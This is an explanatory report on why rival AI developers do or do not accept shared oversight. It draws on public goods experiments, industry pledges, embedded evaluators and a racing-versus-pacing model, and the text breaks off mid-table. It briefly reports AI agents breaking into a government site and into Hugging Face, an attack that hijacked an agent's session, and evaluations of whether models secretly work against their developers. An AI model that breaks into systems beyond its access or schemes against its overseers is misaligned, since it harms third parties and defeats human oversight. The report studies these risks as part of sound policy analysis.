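# Voluntary adoption of shared oversight by competing AI developers

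## What is shared oversight, and why might a company refuse it?

Shared oversight means monitoring, auditing or limits that apply to several competing companies under common rules or a common monitor. In artificial intelligence (AI), these are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and several of their own leaders have warned that the technology could do enormous damage. Their willingness to accept shared oversight when no law forces them to depends on their incentives, and economists have studied similar questions in laboratory experiments for decades.

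Shared oversight differs from company-by-company oversight, in which each company arranges outside scrutiny for itself, on its own terms. A pledge by six American companies seems to be company-by-company oversight. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of a White House statement, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. They promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. This classification is tentative because the quoted statement does not specify whether the companies will share an auditor or a set of minimum standards.

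Government regulation differs from both because a company cannot decline it. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A voluntary scheme could contain the same tests, but a company that disliked them could stay out and go on selling in Australia.

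Shared oversight comes in several strengths. From weak to strong:

1. Common standards. Companies agree on a text that describes good practice. The loosest version is a statement of principles, such as the ten that King Charles set out in December 2026 with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the drafters did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system.
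2. Incident reporting. Companies tell a common body, or each other, when something goes wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a restricted part of an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI told the government in September, by a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. A common reporting rule would fix a deadline and an addressee.
3. Mutual testing. Rivals examine one another's models, which exposes a good deal more than a written report does.
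4. A common auditor. One body inspects every member by the same yardstick, or accredits the auditors who do. Accreditation is among the planned functions of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.
5. Binding limits. Companies commit not to go past a certain point. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind in November 2026. They would hold until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. As do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes, Pachocki did not specify where the initial limit should lie.

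### The public goods game

The usual explanation for refusing such schemes starts with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing less or nothing. Economists study it with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player keeps money or puts it into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players.

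Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used a standard version. Four players hold 20 tokens each. Every token that anyone pays in returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group as a whole gets back 1.6. If player *i* pays in $g_i$, that player earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

If all four contribute their 20 tokens, the pot holds 80 and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three contributors earn 0.4 × 60 = 24 each, while the free rider earns the same 24 and keeps the original 20, for a total of 44.

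| How many of the other three pay in 20 | Earnings from paying in 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20, because a player who contributes 20 gets only 8 back. Someone who cares only about their own earnings will therefore keep everything, whatever they expect the others to do. Four such players finish with 20 each, but they would have had 32 each if all of them had contributed everything.

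An AI company's contribution is safety work that takes time or resources away from its products, such as testing that delays a release, or researchers and computing power that could have gone into the next model. The public good is a lower risk of a disaster or public backlash that would hurt every company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms whose profits both end permanently if a disaster occurs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the threat as an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979. Customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one firm's product, so a firm that takes fewer precautions still profits from its competitors' higher standards. Firms also benefit from safety research they did not fund. Trout concedes that no AI accident of that severity had yet happened,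 so the reputational argument rests on analogies with other industries.

Some safety work does not fit the game because competition already rewards it. For example, a company that stops its models from inventing facts will win customers. Trout's claim is about rare catastrophes, where prevention brings a firm little reliable market reward. Trout cites two kinds of evidence that companies neglect safety: press reports of rushed safety evaluations, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is decent evidence that companies spend too little on safety, but much weaker evidence that free riding is the reason.

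*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which maps the research literature, finds that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Even companies that want to cooperate may have no way to commit themselves to it, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats as a separate obstacle from free riding.

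The game leaves out relative position, which matters a great deal to these companies. In the formula above, a player loses nothing when another player earns more, but a company may lose customers, its best engineers or its next round of funding when a competitor pulls ahead. Trout argues that many AI startups run at large losses and depend on rapid growth to keep their investors, so they probably see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than liability for a rare catastrophe. Some executives also appear to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will decide the fate of humanity, and they will therefore see coming second as a serious loss.

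If players also care about rank, the game changes in two ways. A player who keeps the tokens always finishes exactly 20 ahead of one who pays, so restraint by one company alone becomes even less attractive. But when all four pay, nobody gains on anyone else, which favours rules that bind every rival. Real companies, however, do not start level. A common cap on capability lets the laggards catch up with the leader, while a common pause freezes their order, so either rule gives some company a reason to refuse that is unrelated to free riding. A company may also suspect the founders' motives. 李 reports a worry in the industry that the planned standards authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models.

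### Joining, complying and reducing risk

Evaluating a proposal for shared oversight means asking whether companies will join, whether they will comply once they have joined, and whether the scheme reduces risk. Each question needs its own evidence, because a company can join a scheme and then break its rules, or follow every rule of a scheme that does nothing to prevent a disaster.

A 2011 experiment by McEvoy and colleagues shows that people may join a scheme and then break its rules. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019), a survey of 39 studies, describes the experiment. Players in groups of ten could join a scheme that penalised members for contributing less than the full amount. In one version, the scheme took effect only if all ten joined. At first, 98% of players joined, and 87% of those complied. By the last round, 93% still joined,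 but only 63% of them complied. Cheaters were penalised only 80% of the time, but the penalty was large enough to leave them worse off on average. Dannenberg and Gallier are unsure why so many members still broke the rules, and suggest that some were gambling on escaping the penalty.

Laboratory games can't answer the question about risk because the experimenter guarantees the return on every token, and nobody can guarantee the return on safety work. Pachocki's proposed limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Even if every company complied, a perplexity limit would reduce the danger only to the extent that perplexity tracks whatever makes a model dangerous. A scheme might also look effective because its members were already more careful than non-members, rather than because of its rules. Economists call this a selection effect.

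### Willing cooperators need information

Real players contribute more than the table predicts. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) classified a third of its participants as free riders and half as conditional cooperators, who contribute if they see others contribute or expect them to, and only as much as those others do.

Fischbacher and Gächter later repeated the measurement with 140 students in Zurich. Each student stated how much they would give for every whole-number average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member's answers determined an actual payment, so an insincere answer could cost money. By this test, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders, who gave zero in every case. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point as the others' average rose and then lowered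 them, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten rounds of the game, in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the fall to imperfect matching, meaning that on average people gave a little less than they expected others to give. When players saw that contributions were lower than expected, they expected less in the next round and gave less again. Contributions can fall this way even in a group with no free riders. Suppose each player gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. A contribution of 10 in the first round falls to 8 in the second and about 1.3 by the tenth.

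If the managers of an AI company think like conditional cooperators, the effort they put into safety depends on how much they believe their rivals are doing. Most safety work is hidden from outsiders, who can see that a rival has delayed a release but can't easily tell whether it used the time for testing. Managers who would match an honest effort therefore have to guess whether rivals are making one, and if they guess that rivals are doing little, they will do little themselves. Common monitoring tells them what rivals are doing, so a company may accept inspectors in its own offices in order to have its rivals inspected too.

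More information does not always increase cooperation, though. The Zurich students learned their group's total after every round, and contributions fell anyway. They nearly always expected people to give more than they actually did, so the totals disappointed them. Monitoring helps a willing cooperator who has been too pessimistic, or whose rivals behave better because they know someone is watching.

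### Who pays for the monitor

Monitoring costs money and is a public good. Every company gains from knowing that its rivals comply, even one that paid nothing towards the inspectors.

Players in the game may fail to buy a monitor even when it would leave them all better off. A monitor might cost 24 tokens and reliably get all four players to contribute, which would raise each player's total from 20 to 32 before paying for the monitor. If they split the cost evenly, each pays 6 and finishes with 26. But no player would buy the monitor alone, since that player would finish with 8. And if three players are willing to pay 8 each, the fourth does best to let them, finishing with 32 while they finish with 24. Paying for the monitor therefore creates a second free-rider problem. A cheap enough monitor avoids this problem. If it cost 10, a single player could pay for it and finish with 22, which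 is still better than having no monitor.

Groups in laboratory experiments do sometimes pay for shared enforcement. In a 2012 experiment by Andreoni and Gee, which Dannenberg and Gallier also describe, players in groups of four received an extra sum and decided how much of it to invest in a rule that would punish the lowest contributor. If the investments reached a threshold, the rule took effect for the remaining rounds. Otherwise, the players got their investments back. 85% of groups funded the rule, and they earned more than the other groups even after paying for it. The refund probably helped, because nobody risked paying for a scheme that never started. AI companies would not have that assurance unless a scheme's founders provided it.

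Cost strongly affects whether groups adopt a penalty scheme, even when everyone has to share it. In a 2014 experiment, Markussen and colleagues offered groups a scheme strong enough to deter free riding. On the first vote, about 71% of groups chose it when it was cheap and 17% when it was expensive. The groups that rejected the expensive scheme had some reason to, because its cost used up the gain from higher contributions, leaving average earnings about the same as with no scheme.

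Besides the auditor's fee, oversight takes up an AI company's staff time and computing power, and details of a model could leak to a competitor. Under company-by-company oversight, each company pays for its own auditor, so companies don't have to agree on how to split the bill. This may be part of why it is easier to get. But the auditor then depends on its client for income, so rivals have less reason to trust the findings. Trout proposes that governments require AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. If the insurer were a mutual, which its policyholders own, the mandate would in effect make every developer help fund joint safety research. That would deal with free riding on the bill, but it is government regulation, which a company could not refuse.

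## What oversight have AI companies accepted so far?

By December 2026 the leading AI companies had let outsiders into their offices, shown them unreleased models and signed several joint statements about safety. Nearly all of this oversight covered one company at a time. The exceptions were a round of mutual testing between two companies in 2025 and one evaluator's joint assessment of four companies in early 2026. Three companies were also planning a common standards body. No scheme in operation let a shared monitor penalise a company for breaking the rules.

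### Early pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine more signed over the following year. The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety research and good practice. Three years later Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer still outside the forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Neither arrangement included inspections or penalties.

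Sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, made a promise that looked stricter at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own level and judged for itself whether it had exceeded it, so oversight remained within each company.

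The evidence on whether companies kept these promises is patchy. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House text, based on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. A low score may mean that a company did not disclose its security measures, not that it had none. A rival deciding whether to match a company's efforts would also have trouble telling which was true.

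Some companies also wrote rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets levels of safeguards to match levels of dangerous capability. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy stated which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. Anthropic had still not published the detailed warning signs it had once promised.

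A larger retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the worry about losing ground to competitors. Anthropic could change the rule because it had written it, and it faced only criticism for doing so.

Two forms of outside testing had started by 2025. In one, government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with individual companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute. CAISI found two security holes that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its testers combined these holes with an attack that hijacks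 the AI itself, and could take over the agent's session in about half of their attempts. This is some evidence that outside testing reduces risk. An institute that tests several companies could become a common monitor, but each company negotiates its own agreement and can decline to renew it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. It was a light form of shared oversight because only two companies took part, the models were already on the market, and neither company had to change anything in response to what the other found.

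### One evaluator, four companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has come closest to being a common auditor so far. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they used internally and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR examined whether AI agents might have the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them.

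Each of the four companies received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the public version. xAI was not one of the four. The only penalty for a bad finding was publicity.

This exercise was shared oversight because one evaluator examined four rivals. METR has done most of its other work with one company at a time. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times between October 2025 and May 2026, and it tested the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In a review of a risk report, the developer argues that its models are safe and the reviewer looks for flaws in the argument, so the developer chooses most of the evidence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of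 them. It therefore doesn't depend on developers for fees, as auditors usually do, but it still needs them to grant access.

### Plans for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to test the most advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government supervision. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception.

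Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first hand over their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, but the rules would cover frontier models from any country. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

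The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal on social media within a day, but their endorsements did not commit them to joining. xAI's Elon Musk was the most guarded, calling it a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for stronger oversight by a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

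Hassabis expected companies to take part because being tested would be prestigious, a sign that a developer had reached the frontier. Fear of the government may have mattered at least as much. About a month earlier, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 had shown that the US government could take a leading model offline overnight. TechCentral presents the proposal as the industry's attempt to prevent a repeat of that chaos. If so, the companies' enthusiasm is poor evidence that they would accept shared oversight without such a threat.

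Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. The Information reported those talks in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

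Later that month the plan acquired a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the reporters of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays the planned functions:

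- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- defining what the companies' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice;
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors.

The work on existing commitments could be important. Anthropic decided for itself what its promise about the fourth safety level had meant, but a shared body could have interpreted it independently.

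In late September, the working group still disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had yet set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. Without such powers, it could write a common rulebook and certify auditors, but a member that ignored the rules would lose, at most, its reputation.

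The government's role was also unsettled. The companies had first wanted federal oversight of the body. The White House told them to reach an industry consensus before it got involved, and a draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies went ahead alone, though some of their representatives still hoped for a link with the government later.

The choice of advisers may also create conflicts of interest. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but the authority would be setting qualifications for auditors with advice from the head of one auditor, and rules for OpenAI with advice from a member of its foundation's board. It is unclear whether the authority had started work by December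 2026.

Meta was not among the companies planning it. On September 15 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. A company can hold back a model without a common rule, but its rivals cannot count on it to do so again. Meta had not rejected all outside scrutiny, since it had already taken part in METR's joint assessment.

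### The White House Accord

Two weeks later Meta did sign a joint text. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the document, in which each company promises four layers of control:

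1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
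4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer brings in outsiders, and each company hires its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The Accord is therefore company-by-company oversight, and its one shared element is the signatories' agreement to meet regularly and work out common standards and best practices. The deadlines Sputnik reported for the same six companies don't make the oversight shared unless the companies agree on one set of standards and let someone check all of them against it.

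The four layers don't require a company to publish what its auditor finds. If the auditor decides that the controls are failing, it tells the company's own board. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. However, the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

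Six companies signed a text that lets each pick its own auditor, but only three were building a body that might bind them to common rules. This is consistent with companies joining more readily when a scheme asks less of them, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. King Charles's ten Dumfries House Principles ask for even less. According to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the signatories include Microsoft, which had not signed the Accord. The principles took about two months to negotiate, from the meeting in Scotland to publication in early December.

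### Employee-level access at Anthropic

By December, the most intrusive oversight any AI company had agreed to was letting outside evaluators work inside it. Amodei proposed this in his September essay, and Anthropic committed to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged on September 12 that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Outsiders who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators.

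OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each send one researcher to examine its system for monitoring its own AI agents between July 21 and August 11. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

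A reader of such a summary can't tell a clean result from a censored one. Control over publication therefore became the main point of dispute that autumn. In October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Companies also worried that evaluators might pass what they learned to a competitor. These fears are reasonable, since METR works with several rivals at once. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, details of how a company trains a model may help competitors and also explain why the model misbehaves.

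Anthropic then made a concession, announcing on October 15 that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, also a Reuters story, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits.

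METR does not need Anthropic's approval before it publishes, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, because readers will at least know where the gaps are and whether METR thinks they matter.

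METR stands alone on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
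- The top tier has similar publication rights and adds access close to that of an employee.

Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can neither choose its inspectors nor ask them to leave. If METR reports that Anthropic has broken its own rules, the consequence is bad publicity, so this is still company-by-company oversight despite the depth of access.

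### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task, and the terms differ a good deal.

Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR had also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

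Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi, remarks that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He seems right, because helping a developer debug its models is useful but isn't an auditor's job.

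| Evaluator | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | No interviews in the announced terms | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
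| Transluce at OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, control over access can become control over publication. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which is useful because a refusal would itself look bad. But an employee whom OpenAI has not approved cannot raise a concern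 with Apollo privately, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers worried that OpenAI's new safety program would not be enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes her as arguing that interviews matter because employees help an outsider find blind spots. An assessor with a fixed list of questions and people can check what the company already suspects, but is less likely to find something the company has overlooked or would rather not discuss.

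Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called Altman's pledge an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment. Former employees may hold a grudge, but these two had seen the negotiations or the evaluators' work firsthand, and the published terms support their complaint.

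Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's study is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Her statement does not answer the complaint, because Altman had promised access like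 an employee's, and an employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. The assessors may well get the access she describes, and the studies may find important problems.

OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company instead said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. This is plausible, because the Accord calls only for an outside evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work. The four agreements can therefore satisfy the Accord, which OpenAI signed with its rivals, without fulfilling the pledge its chief executive made on his own.

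It is also unclear how far OpenAI acted of its own accord. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for acting when nobody was forcing it to. ITPro suggests that political pressure forced it to act, and notes that California sued OpenAI in the same week over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents. No law required the agreements, so they count as voluntary, but a company facing a lawsuit over its safety record has additional reasons to invite inspectors.

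None of the four studies addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, though thezvi considers checking this the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR does cover the company's practices, so METR will see far more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic, that may only be because it had more access. A company that allows more scrutiny than its rivals therefore risks looking like the most dangerous of them.

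## When does a profit-seeking AI company gain from restraint?

A company that slows its research gives up income now, and the return depends on its rivals. Economists and game theorists have built formal models to work out when that return is large enough for a company that cares only about its own profit. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so the models can't forecast what OpenAI or Google will do, but they can show which conditions restraint depends on.

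*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model of this kind, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. As EA Forum's *AI race* notes, the model fits any technology that gives the first team a disproportionate share of the benefits and lets teams trade precautions for speed. More teams, or more enmity between them, can raise the danger. But each team chooses its precautions only once, so it cannot offer to slow down if the others do, or speed up again when it catches one of them cheating.

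### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, soon after Amodei called on AI companies to pace the frontier, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

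A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one, whatever the firms do. It stands for the level of capability that safety research and public institutions are ready for. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

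Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, for example, one unit of progress raises a firm's profit by 35%, and the same progress by its rival lowers it by 18%. If both advance by one unit, both earn about 11% more. Each firm maximises its expected profit over all future time, discounted at a rate *r*:

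$$V_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt-\Lambda_t}\, e^{\alpha A_{it}-\beta A_{jt}}\,dt$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the hazard accumulated up to time *t*, so $e^{-\Lambda_t}$ is the probability that no disaster has happened yet.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. What a firm does under the pacing strategy depends on where the two firms stand:

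- If they are level and below the threshold, both race, because there is no risk yet.
- If they are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, which keeps them on it.
- If they are level and above it, both pause until the threshold catches up. If it is too far behind, they race instead.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader does whatever pays best in response, which may mean waiting or pulling further ahead.

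Pacing does not require a firm to slow down when it is losing. Similarly, under its revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

To see when pacing pays, suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and that the firms start level on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α−β) and they face no risk. If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at the rate α−β, until a disaster ends them. As a multiple of its current profit per unit of time, each firm's expected value is

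$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \quad\text{from pacing, and}\quad R = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} \quad\text{from racing.}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard of disaster, λ, is at least (1−*g*)(α−β), the growth that pacing gives up. With *g* = 0.5 and α−β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.05 per unit of time, or roughly a 5% annual chance of disaster if the unit is a year. With a discount rate of 0.15 and a hazard of 0.10, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing is worth 6.7. If the hazard is 0.02 instead, pacing is still worth 10 years, but racing is worth 14.3.

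If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same comparison works with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing hazard does.

Firms may not stick to a strategy that would benefit them both. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from its own. Fudenberg and Koh find two cut-offs, and the lower one is the same (1−*g*)(α−β). Below it, pacing along the threshold is not an equilibrium, because either firm can switch to racing and guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

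The upper cut-off is (1−*g*)α. Imagine a firm on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. By moving at speed *g* until the rival catches up, the leader gives up growth of (1−*g*)α and avoids the hazard for a while. If the hazard is above (1−*g*)α, this pays even though the rival will never slow down in return, so racing at all times stops being an equilibrium. With the numbers above, the cut-offs are 0.05 and 0.15:

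| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
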